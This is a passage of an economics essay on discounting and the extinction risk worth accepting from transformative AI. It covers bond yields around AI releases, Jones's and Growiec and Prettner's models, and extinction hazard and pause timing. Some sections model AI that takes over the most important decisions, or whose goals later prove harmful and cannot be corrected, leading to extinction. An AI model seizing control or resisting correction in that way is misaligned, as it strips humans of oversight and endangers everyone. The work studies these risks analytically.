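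### Bond markets up to late 2026

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on a public site expected general AI sooner. Yields changed little around the other 13.

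This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. If their theory is right and η is 2, the 30 releases together lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of either extinction or such abundance that asset prices stop mattering by about 2.9 points. Both changes seem implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi suggest other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI enriches people who save a large share of their income. AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. They say their data cannot settle the question.

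The result also depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, confirmed that yields fell around the releases of closed models but found that they rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Across both kinds, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

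In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the economists who proposed the interest-rate test, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Real rates then rose sharply. By August they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). By 17 November, long-term US real yields were at their highest in more than two decades (EconoTimes, *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession*, 2026).

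The rise fits the original prediction better than the earlier declines did, but it has several possible causes. A Reuters columnist attributes part of it to AI, citing an expected surge in productivity and a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. Long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, partly over fears of tighter data-centre rules. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen too if AI had been pushing them up.

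One week of trading is weak evidence that AI had raised yields. They fell when AI shares dropped in October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026), but frightened investors often buy government bonds, which lowers yields whether or not AI had raised them. Yields rose again in November as investors worried that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation. Even if AI is responsible for much of the year's increase, heavy borrowing to build data centres would be enough to explain it, without anyone expecting consumption to grow at 10% a year or humanity to go extinct.

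### What a planner can take from market rates

Market rates are useful for small decisions. A government that borrows to fund safety research pays the real interest rate, and can reasonably ask whether the research is worth more than other uses of the money.

Market interest rates are a poor guide to a long delay or to the value of avoiding extinction. They reflect the growth investors already expect, which the delay would change. They also combine growth and extinction risk, which matter to a planner in different ways. If rates rise because people expect to be rich, extra consumption later is worth less, but future lives are worth about as much as before. If rates rise because people fear that AI will kill everyone, the planner has already counted that danger as launch risk and should not discount for it again.

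A 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would raise real yields by 0.74 percentage points. If a planner with a welfare discount rate, d, of 1% added that increase to d, the longest delay worth accepting in the simple launch model would shrink by 43%, and the planner would end safety research sooner because investors had become more afraid of AI.

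## Develop or never: how the rate changes the extinction risk worth accepting

If a ban on superintelligence were permanent, or if further waiting stopped making AI safer, people would have to choose between developing superintelligence at a given launch risk and never developing it. The risk cutoff is the highest launch risk at which developing it is better than never developing it. A lower discount rate can raise the cutoff, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the kind of benefits and when they arrive.

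### A model in which the rate cancels

In the simpler of two models by Jones, people decide how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. The model is static, as Markus Academy (2023) notes in its summary of a Jones lecture. All the growth and risk occur at the moment of decision, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

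Let k be the extinction risk from a year of use, c yearly consumption, u(c) the welfare it provides and u′(c) the welfare from an extra dollar. Another year of use is worthwhile while

k × u(c) / d < g × c × u′(c) / d

The left side is the expected loss from extinction, and the right side is the gain from higher consumption. Both last forever, so both contain the factor 1/d, which cancels. A planner with a welfare discount rate of 0.1% should therefore stop the AI at the same point as one with a rate of 7%. Population size cancels in the same way.

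This leaves a comparison between growth and danger. People should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/k years of consumption, which is 10 in this example. Jones puts the current US figure at 6. How much richer people must become before it reaches 10 depends on the curvature, η.

| Curvature (η) | Best years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
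| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, g/k is 5. The average American already values a year of life at more than that, and so should never want to switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. But with η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should want 5.4 years of use, at a total extinction risk of about 10%.

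### When the rate stops cancelling

The cancellation depends on two assumptions, that the economy would not grow without AI and that people cannot wait.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets the danger build up over time and adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In one case, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. With η = 1, people should now stop the AI when

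u(c) = (g − g0)/k − g0/d

where g0 is ordinary growth. The discount rate is back, because extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth still to come, and patient people give that more weight. Using the same 10% growth and 1% yearly risk as before, they should run the AI for 15 years at a discount rate of 4% and 10 years at 2%. At 1% they should not run it at all.

The discount rate also matters if people can launch later. Jones's planner with η = 2 would run the AI for 4.5 years. Launching offers a 95.6% chance of a life worth 6.36 units a year, or 6.08 units on average, compared with 6 units without AI. Waiting a year loses only 0.08 units. At a discount rate of 2%, reducing launch risk by one percentage point is worth 3.2 units, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.026 percentage points. At 7%, the threshold is 0.09 points.

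The planner with η = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the only alternative were never to develop AI. But at a 2% discount rate, even this planner should wait a year if that would lower the risk by 0.14 percentage points. Willingness to take a large risk is therefore a poor argument against delay.

### A permanent launch with growth over time

Jones's second model is closer to the decision about transformative AI. People either launch it permanently or never do, and the whole extinction risk comes at launch. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on. The risk cutoff is

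p* = 1 − U0/U1

where U0 is the value of the future without AI and U1 its value after a successful launch. With today's consumption set at 1 and η above 1, each of these has the form

U = ū/d − 1 / ((η − 1)(d + (η − 1)g))

where ū is the ceiling on welfare in a year. Here d is pure time preference minus population growth, since a growing population means that more people enjoy the later years. Jones sets d at 2% and growth without AI at 2%. With η = 2 and a ceiling of 7, the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325 units without AI. Growth of 10% raises this to 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

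The next table gives his cutoffs for 10% growth and for unlimited consumption immediately after launch, with the yearly death rate either staying at 1% or falling to 0.5%.

| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

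When η is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so unlimited consumption adds little to the welfare that 10% growth would eventually provide. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", a point at which growth becomes infinite.

Jones's formula also gives the cutoffs at other discount rates. The table below assumes that AI does not change death rates and that growth after launch is 10%. The last column assumes that faster growth begins only twenty years after launch.

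| Welfare discount rate (d) | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 2, growth delayed by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 24% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 15% | 5.6% | 1.0% |

With η = 1, a more patient planner accepts more extinction risk. Welfare has no ceiling, so the gap between the fast-growing and slow-growing economies keeps widening, and a patient planner gives more weight to the distant years when that gap is largest.

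With η = 2, a very patient planner accepts hardly any risk, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway and AI only gets them there sooner. That head start is worth at most 40 units (1/0.02 − 1/0.10), however long the future lasts. Extinction destroys a future worth about 7/d, where d is the discount rate. This is 7,000 units at a rate of 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. At low rates, the highest acceptable risk is therefore about 40d/7, or 5.7 times the discount rate, and it falls to zero as the rate does.

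At high rates the cutoff begins to fall again, because extinction would happen at once while growth takes years to make people much richer. The last column shows this more clearly. A planner with a 7% rate accepts a 5.6% risk if faster growth starts immediately, but only 1% if it starts twenty years later.

A delay of that kind is plausible. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the economy even after AI masters many others. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so he estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2% richer. He expects the large benefits to arrive slowly but warns that harms "can come quickly".

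Even when the risk is below these cutoffs, waiting can be better than launching now. Suppose the risk is 4%, η is 2, growth would rise to 10% immediately after launch, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. At discount rates of 2% and 7%, launching now is better than never launching, but it is better still to wait about eleven years at 2% and about four at 7%. Jones notes that his calculations apply once waiting can no longer lower the risk.

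### Patience and longer lives

When η is 2 or 3, lower death rates raise the cutoff far more than economic growth does. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both concern how many years people live.

He then lowers the planner's discount rate. With unlimited consumption and η = 2, the extinction-risk cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect death rates, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

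| Case | d without AI | d with AI | Value of the future without AI | Value with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original discounting, same death rate | 2% | 2% | 325 | 350 | 7.1% |
| Original discounting, deaths halved | 2% | 1.5% | 325 | 467 | 30% |
| Less discounting, same death rate | 0.55% | 0.55% | 1,234 | 1,273 | 3.1% |
| Less discounting, deaths halved | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1,234 | 14,000 | 91% |

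Halving the death rate lowers d by half a percentage point. A fall from 2% to 1.5% raises the value of the future by about a third, while a fall from 0.55% to 0.05% raises it elevenfold. Extinction is also a much greater loss at 0.05% than at 1.5%, but this doesn't lower the cutoff, because the cutoff depends on the ratio between the value of the future with AI and its value without AI.

The death rate affects d through population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years there are about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI. Most of the extra value in the last row comes from these additional people, and much less comes from longer lives for people alive at launch.

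Jones recognises this concern and checks it with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner does not discount. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the population doubles and then stays constant. Total welfare doubles too, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

The check shows that the cutoff can be high without endless population growth, but the figure falls from 91% to 50% and still depends on a larger population. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population stayed at its original size, the number of years lived in each century would not change. Longer lives would then add nothing for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, and the cutoff with less discounting would return to 3.1%. A planner who counts only people already alive would still value those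 people's extra years, as in Bostrom's model.

### Separate rates for individuals and society

The model in the published paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), avoids the 91% result. Houlden explains that the model uses one discount rate to compare generations and another for the years within a person's life, as Eden does.

Suppose people discount their own later years at 1% a year and face an annual death rate of 1%. A life then contains 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 25%. This is the limit when the planner gives every generation equal weight, because the benefit of faster growth is then negligible beside the value of all future lives.

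*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) summarises published results in which people would accept an extinction risk of at most 2% for growth alone when η is 2 or 3. If AI also halves death rates, they would accept a risk of about 25%, even with no discounting between generations.

The cutoff still depends on how much people discount their own later years. The same calculation would give a cutoff of 50% if they did not discount those years at all, and 12.5% at a rate of 3%. Patience within a life therefore raises the risk worth accepting for longer lives, while patience between generations lowers the risk worth accepting for faster growth. Using a single discount rate obscures the fact that these effects can oppose each other for the same planner.

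Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a reason to treat the two differently. They find that having children can partly or fully offset the risk of individual death, depending on how much people care about their descendants, but nothing similarly offsets the risk of extinction. For someone who cares mainly about the survival of a family or of humanity, a cure for cancer justifies much less extinction risk than Jones's calculation implies.

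### Certain extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over the most important decisions from people. They argue that very rapid growth requires such a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% a year with one.

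They first suppose that the takeover will certainly lead to extinction, but not immediately. People become rich and enjoy it until a known date, when everyone dies. They ask how distant that date must be for a planner to prefer this future to one with slow growth and no extinction.

The table shows their results for η = 1.5 and growth of 30%. It also gives the highest acceptable probability of extinction at the moment of takeover, if humanity otherwise survives forever. The last column is for AI with goals that are good at first but later prove harmful and cannot be corrected, causing extinction after fifty years. That column already includes a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction.

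| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable risk of extinction after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 118 years | 0.28% | 3.3% |

The dates and the immediate risks express the same judgment in two ways. At a 3% rate, the years beyond the 196th after takeover hold 0.28% of the future's total value, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately. At 0.2%, those later years still hold about two thirds of the value, and the planner insists on thousands more years.

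A higher discount rate always makes later extinction more acceptable relative to immediate extinction. At 5%, the planner accepts about twelve times as much risk of extinction in fifty years as of immediate extinction, but at 0.2% the delay makes almost no difference.

### Do patient planners accept more immediate risk?

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because it gives more weight to the wealth that follows a successful takeover. Their results support this only in some cases. The table gives their cutoffs for 30% growth.

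| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.080% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

The claim holds throughout the column for η = 1. With η = 1.5, patience raises the cutoff only very slightly between 5% and 3%, from 0.278% to 0.280%, and then lowers it. With η = 2, it lowers the cutoff at every step. (One passage of the paper gives the figure for η = 1.5 and a 3% rate as 0.0028%, but both the results and the later discussion put it at 0.28%.)

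Their explanation leaves out the future without AI, which also becomes more valuable when the discount rate falls. If η is above 1, people in that future also eventually become rich enough that more consumption hardly matters. The advantage of faster growth is therefore finite even without discounting, while the value of survival grows without limit as the discount rate falls. The cutoff must then fall to zero along with the discount rate, as it does in Jones's model without longer lives.

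At η = 0.7, the lowest curvature they consider, 30% growth makes the value of a successful takeover infinite at every discount rate in their results. At rates of 1% and above, the planner therefore accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At 0.2%, the future without AI is also infinitely valuable, so the two values cannot be compared.

### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

Jones agrees with Growiec and Prettner on whether a higher discount rate raises or lowers the cutoff when η is above 1 and AI brings only wealth. But at η = 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of several per cent, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts about one in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner's faster growth does not explain the difference, since 30% growth should make people accept more risk than 10% growth.

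Most of the gap comes from the value each model places on being alive. Jones chooses the ceiling on welfare so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption and measure its value from there. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which would mean that people who spend $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year.

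At η = 1, their assumption makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, close to Jones's figure. At η = 1.5 it is worth about 430 years, and at η = 2 about 47,000. A person with η = 1.5 would then give up several years' consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing one year of life, which even cautious people do not do.

If a year of life is worth six years of consumption in their model, with the other assumptions unchanged, the cutoffs for η = 1.5 are much higher.

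| Discount rate | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff with Jones's value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.080% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 16% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with a realistic curvature, a planner would probably avoid such AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion depends heavily on the subsistence level they assume. Setting it at $1,000 a year instead of $1 raises the cutoff at a 3% discount rate from 0.28% to about 9%.

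Jones's value of life is better supported, because it comes from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. But those payments concern small risks to individuals, in a world that carries on after they die. They don't include whatever people would pay to ensure humanity survives, so his cutoffs may still be too high for a planner who cares about future generations.

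## Extinction hazard as a reason to discount

A planner who gives future generations full weight still has one reason to discount their welfare, the chance that they will never exist. The size of this discount depends on the risk of extinction, which AI might raise or lower.

### Why a constant hazard works like a discount rate

Suppose that every year there is a chance h of a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive. The chance that humanity survives t years is (1 − h)^t, or very nearly e^(−ht). A benefit B that is due in t years arrives only if people are still there to enjoy it, so its expected value is

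B × e^(−ht)

Multiplying B by e^(−ht) is the same as discounting it at the rate h. The factor e^(−ht) is only the probability that people who live later will exist, so the planner doesn't care less about them.

Adding up the chances of survival over all future years gives an expected future of 1/h years, which is 1,000 years at an annual hazard of 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. The median is shorter, at 693 and 69 years respectively, because a few very long futures raise the average.

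Extinction hazard is a reason to discount only because nobody knows when the catastrophe will come. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a known extinction date would not change how people weigh the years before it against each other. It also shows that a planner with no pure time preference should discount at exactly the hazard rate, h, if births replace deaths. Someone who cares only about their own life should add their yearly chance of dying to h, as people effectively do in Bostrom's model.

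### The Stern Review's 0.1%

Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, but without any discounting the benefits of a stable climate could add up to infinity. He assumed an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which kept the total finite. The hazard covered only background dangers, not extinction caused by climate change. The British government's discount rate also includes an allowance for catastrophe.

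In the online discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls Stern's 0.1% figure a guess. He says Stern wanted the highest discount rate he could justify ethically, to make his conclusions more convincing, and could not go much above 0.1% without sounding alarmist. Beard points out that about 0.8% of people in the UK die each year. Stern's figure therefore implies that extinction makes up more than a tenth of the average person's risk of dying in the near future.

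At an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, which many people would find plausible. But the chance of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, is less than 1 in 22,000. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that this is much too low, and that the mistake is being certain of one fixed rate.

The essay cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose the true annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Humanity's expected survival time is then the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant hazard of about 0.018% would give the same result, while the average of the two hazards, 0.055%, would give only about 1,800 years. The lower hazard counts for more because, if anyone is alive in the distant future, the hazard was probably low all along.

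Most disasters should also add less to h than their frequency suggests, because they would leave survivors. In one survey, security experts' median estimate was a 5% chance that a nuclear war between great powers would kill at least 80 million people within twenty years. That is about 0.26% a year. If one in twenty such wars led to extinction, they would add only 0.013% a year to h.

### Dangers that AI would end and dangers it would not

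How a danger affects the best launch date depends on whether AI would end it. Let a be the yearly chance of extinction from causes AI would not change, and b the yearly chance from causes a successful launch would end. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war might belong in b. Launch risk, p, differs from both because people face it once, on a date they choose.

In the simple launch model, a successful launch is then worth 1/(ρ + a), and people discount it during the wait at ρ + a + b. With w as the value of a year before launch relative to a year after it, waiting pays while launch risk falls each year by more than

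(ρ + a)(1 − p − w) + b(1 − p)

The first part is the earlier condition, with ρ + a as the welfare discount rate. The second part is new and does not contain w. Humanity would face the hazard a whether or not it launched, so people who wait lose only the difference between life now and life after launch. The hazard b is an extra danger that launching would end, and it threatens the whole future no matter how good life is now.

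The table shows the best delay assuming no pure time preference, a starting risk of 10% and safety progress of 10% a year. In the cases where AI ends the hazard, almost no danger remains afterwards.

| Yearly hazard before launch | Life before launch worth nothing (w = 0) | Worth half as much (w = 0.5) | Worth four fifths as much (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, unaffected by AI | 23 years | 30 years | 39 years |
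| 0.1%, ended by AI | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| 1%, unaffected by AI | 1 year | 7.9 years | 17 years |
| 1%, ended by AI | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

People who are content with life as it is have good reason to wait if AI would leave other dangers unchanged, but their contentment makes no difference if AI would end those dangers.

Never launching AI is also much worse if AI would end an extinction hazard. Suppose AI would reduce the total hazard from 0.11% to 0.01% a year, and w is 0.8. If the only alternative is never to launch, a planner with no pure time preference should accept a launch risk of up to 93%, because something else will eventually kill everyone. With a pure time preference of 1%, the limit falls to 27%. But if the launch risk starts at 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the planner with no pure time preference should still wait about 23 years.

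### Binder's condition for the best launch date

Binder's 2021 model includes only launch risk and the extinction hazard that AI would eliminate. The objective is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and launches a safe system. That chance is S × A, where S is the chance of surviving until the launch and A = 1 − p is the chance that a system launched then is safe.

Over a short wait, safety research raises this chance at the rate S × A′, where A′ is the yearly rise in A. Possible extinction from other causes lowers it at the rate S × h × A. Waiting therefore helps while

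A′ / A > h

and the best launch date comes when the two sides are equal, as in the simple launch model when life before launch is worth nothing. Since A can't exceed 1, waiting is always right in a year when the chance of a safe launch rises by more than h.

The model also limits the total wait. Safety research can at most raise A from its starting value, A0, to 1, so the best delay can never exceed

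(1/h) × ln(1/A0)

At an annual extinction hazard of 0.1%, the longest delay that could be worthwhile is 105 years if the launch risk starts at 10%, and 693 years if it starts at 50%. A longer delay would lose more than it could gain, even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

The condition only compares launching now with launching slightly later. If research stalled for ten years and then cut launch risk from 10% to 5%, a planner following the condition would launch during the stall. But with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting for the breakthrough would raise the chance of success from 90% to 94%. A planner who expects such an advance should compare launching now with launching after it.

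### How launch risk gets counted twice

Published estimates of existential risk often include AI, which makes them unsuitable as a value for h. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. That includes a 10% chance from AI and roughly 8.6% from other human-made dangers. Spreading the whole one in six evenly over the century gives a hazard of 0.18% a year, about twice the figure without AI.

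If the analyst then also gave the launch its own risk of 10%, they would count the risk from AI twice. In Binder's model, with 10% yearly safety progress, this mistake shortens the best delay from 24 years to 17.

A yearly rate also misrepresents how long the danger lasts. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes a danger that persists, such as nuclear war, from one that people face during a transition. A 10% risk in every decade would leave humanity a 0.5% chance of surviving 500 years, whereas a 10% risk faced once leaves a 90% chance. The essay adds that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. Some risk could persist after a successful launch if people later built other, unsafe systems, and that part would belong in a yearly rate.

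Waiting also carries a risk of extinction from AI if somebody else may launch first. Suppose a government pauses alone, and each year there is a 10% chance that a rival launches with an extinction risk of 20%. If the government's own launch risk is 10%, the rival adds 10% × (20% − 10%), or one percentage point, to the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting. Only the difference between the two risks counts, because a successful launch by the rival would bring the benefits too. This term would disappear if a treaty bound both sides.

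### A hazard that falls later

The value of the distant future depends far more on the hazard in later centuries than on the hazard today. Suppose the hazard is h for N years and h2 forever afterwards. The expected future is then

(1 − e^(−hN)) / h + e^(−hN) / h2

The table uses a hazard of 0.1% for the next 200 years. In the last column, the hazard has only a 10% chance of falling after that, and otherwise stays at 0.1%.

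| Hazard after 200 years | Expected future if the fall is certain | Expected future if the fall has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no fall) | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 8,400 years | 1,700 years |
| 0.001% | 82,000 years | 9,100 years |

The lowest hazard in the table matches the upper limit Ord reports for natural extinction risk. In every row, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the first 200 years. If it does, it can expect to last another 1,000 years if the hazard stays constant, or another 100,000 years in the last row. A planner who used today's hazard as a permanent discount rate would leave out nearly all of those 100,000 years.

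A longer future makes extinction worse, but whether it justifies a longer delay depends on why the hazard falls. With w at zero and a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, cutting launch risk from 10% to 9% justifies a delay of 11 years. If the hazard will fall to 0.001% after 200 years whether or not anyone launches AI, the same cut justifies a delay of almost 1,100 years. If only AI can lower the hazard, the cut still justifies just 11 years, because each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of losing the long future that the delay is meant to protect.

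A pause that slowed all technology could increase the total risk of extinction. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, slower progress keeps humanity at the dangerous stage for longer. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, a stage that lasts 100 years carries a total risk of 9.5%. At half the speed, it lasts 200 years and the risk is 18%. A slower pace could still be safer if people used the extra time to develop protections.

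### Will the hazard fall?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people should not take a large fall in extinction risk for granted. He first assumes that this risk is the same in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth ten years of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the cut removes more danger, but humanity can also expect a shorter future if it survives.

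The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600 years. If the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about 40 years, because humanity would probably not survive that period anyway.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the dangerous period to be short are weak. People who think the risk is high tend to blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some of them hope humanity will become wiser, but they give few details. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel to the settlements.

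He takes a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies spend more on safety, which drives the risk towards zero. But the model's danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technologies. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

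An online debate about the long-term discount rate produced the opposite view. It began with an essay that put the long-run hazard at 1 in 10,000 a year, or about another 8,200 years for humanity. In the essay's forecast, old threats persist, new ones appear, and dangerous tools become cheaper and easier to obtain.

One participant replied that the hazard would probably fall almost to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, local production could help communities recover from disasters, and AI systems that several countries had inspected could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The participant thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching such a state, where the extinction risk might be around one in a million per century. At that rate humanity could expect to survive another 100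 million years, so even a 1% chance of reaching that state would add a million years to its expected future. Confidently forecasting a short future therefore requires near certainty that humanity will never become that safe.

Another participant doubted that safe AI could keep stopping dangerous AI forever, and thought this danger alone might pose a 1% to 5% risk per century. The reply was that a few hostile systems would face an enormous number of safe ones that already controlled the available resources.

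Thorstad is right that the claim that extinction hazard will fall needs an argument, but so does the claim that it will stay high for thousands of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests, as a subjective judgment, a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even that chance would make the future several times as long, on average, as it would be if today's hazard persisted.

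The debate over whether extinction hazard will fall is less informative about a long pause, because several of the strongest reasons to expect a fall involve AI, and Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. If the hazard can fall only with AI, the size of the fall hardly affects the best launch date. Extinction at launch and extinction while waiting would destroy the same future, so the length of that future cancels out of the comparison, and the best date depends on today's hazard and the speed of safety research. The size of the fall matters much more when a planner compares safety with something else, such as research spending or the lives an earlier launch would save.

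### The paradox of doom

If a hazard works like a discount rate, people who come to believe the hazard is higher should become more impatient. Growiec and Prettner's paradox is that this impatience makes them less willing to pay to prevent extinction. When the believed hazard rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, a benefit fifty years away falls from 95% of its full value to 61%. Preventive measures with distant benefits then look less worthwhile, so people neglect them and the danger grows.

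They argue that news about extinction should make people at least as impatient as equally bad news about their own health. The effect should be stronger, they argue, for people who care about their descendants, because having children offsets the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction.

This result is theoretical, and its effect on actual behaviour may be small. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future at an average of about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Adding 0.9 percentage points to either rate would not change most decisions much. Growiec and Prettner also note that governments mostly act as if the hazard were zero, so disbelief may explain more of the neglect than impatience does.

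They allow one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the hazard can approve it and also reduce their estimate of the danger, which makes them more patient again. Their examples are some kinds of safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

But believing that the hazard will fall is not always enough. The table shows how many years two permanent cuts in the hazard would add to the expected length of the future.

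| Hazard before the measure | Gain from cutting it by a tenth | Gain from cutting it to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 11 years | 1,900 years |

The paradox holds for the small cut in hazard, which is worth only a tenth as much in the more dangerous world because most of the danger remains afterwards. The large cut is an exception, since it is worth more there. Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on how low the measure brings the hazard.

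A pause is different because it can lower launch risk, which people face once, without changing the yearly hazard from other causes. The best delay is 23 years when the launch risk starts at 10%, safety progress is 10% a year and AI would end a yearly hazard of 0.1%. If people learn that the launch risk starts at 30% instead, the best delay rises to 34 years. Worse news about AI makes them willing to wait longer, so there is no paradox. It would reappear only if they put launch risk into the discount rate.

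If they learn instead that the hazard from war and disease is 1%, the best delay falls to one year. A pause keeps people exposed to that hazard for longer without lowering it, so the exception does not apply. Choosing the shorter delay is not short-sighted, however, because in this example launching AI ends the danger.

To be worthwhile, the pause must also produce safety progress. In Binder's model, a pause that only postpones the same launch risk has no benefit, and each year of it reduces humanity's chance of a good outcome by a proportion equal to the annual extinction hazard.

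## What government discount rates imply for a delay

Governments set official discount rates so that their departments judge roads, hospitals and regulations in the same way. An official evaluating a pause in AI would probably start from one of these rates. The British headline rate is now 3%, and American agencies went back to 3% and 7% in 2025. These rates apply to money in economies that grow by about 2% a year, so using them for AI requires care about what each one includes.

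### The British rate

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) sets out how UK departments should evaluate public spending and regulation. The Treasury last updated it on 28 October 2026, to change its approach to discounting. Until then, the headline rate was 3.5% after inflation. Under the Ramsey rule, this was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth, assuming η = 1 and consumption growth of 2% a year.

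*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) explains that the 1% for catastrophic risk combined existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. It was therefore never a real estimate of the extinction hazard. If all of it were extinction hazard, humanity's expected future would be only 100 years.

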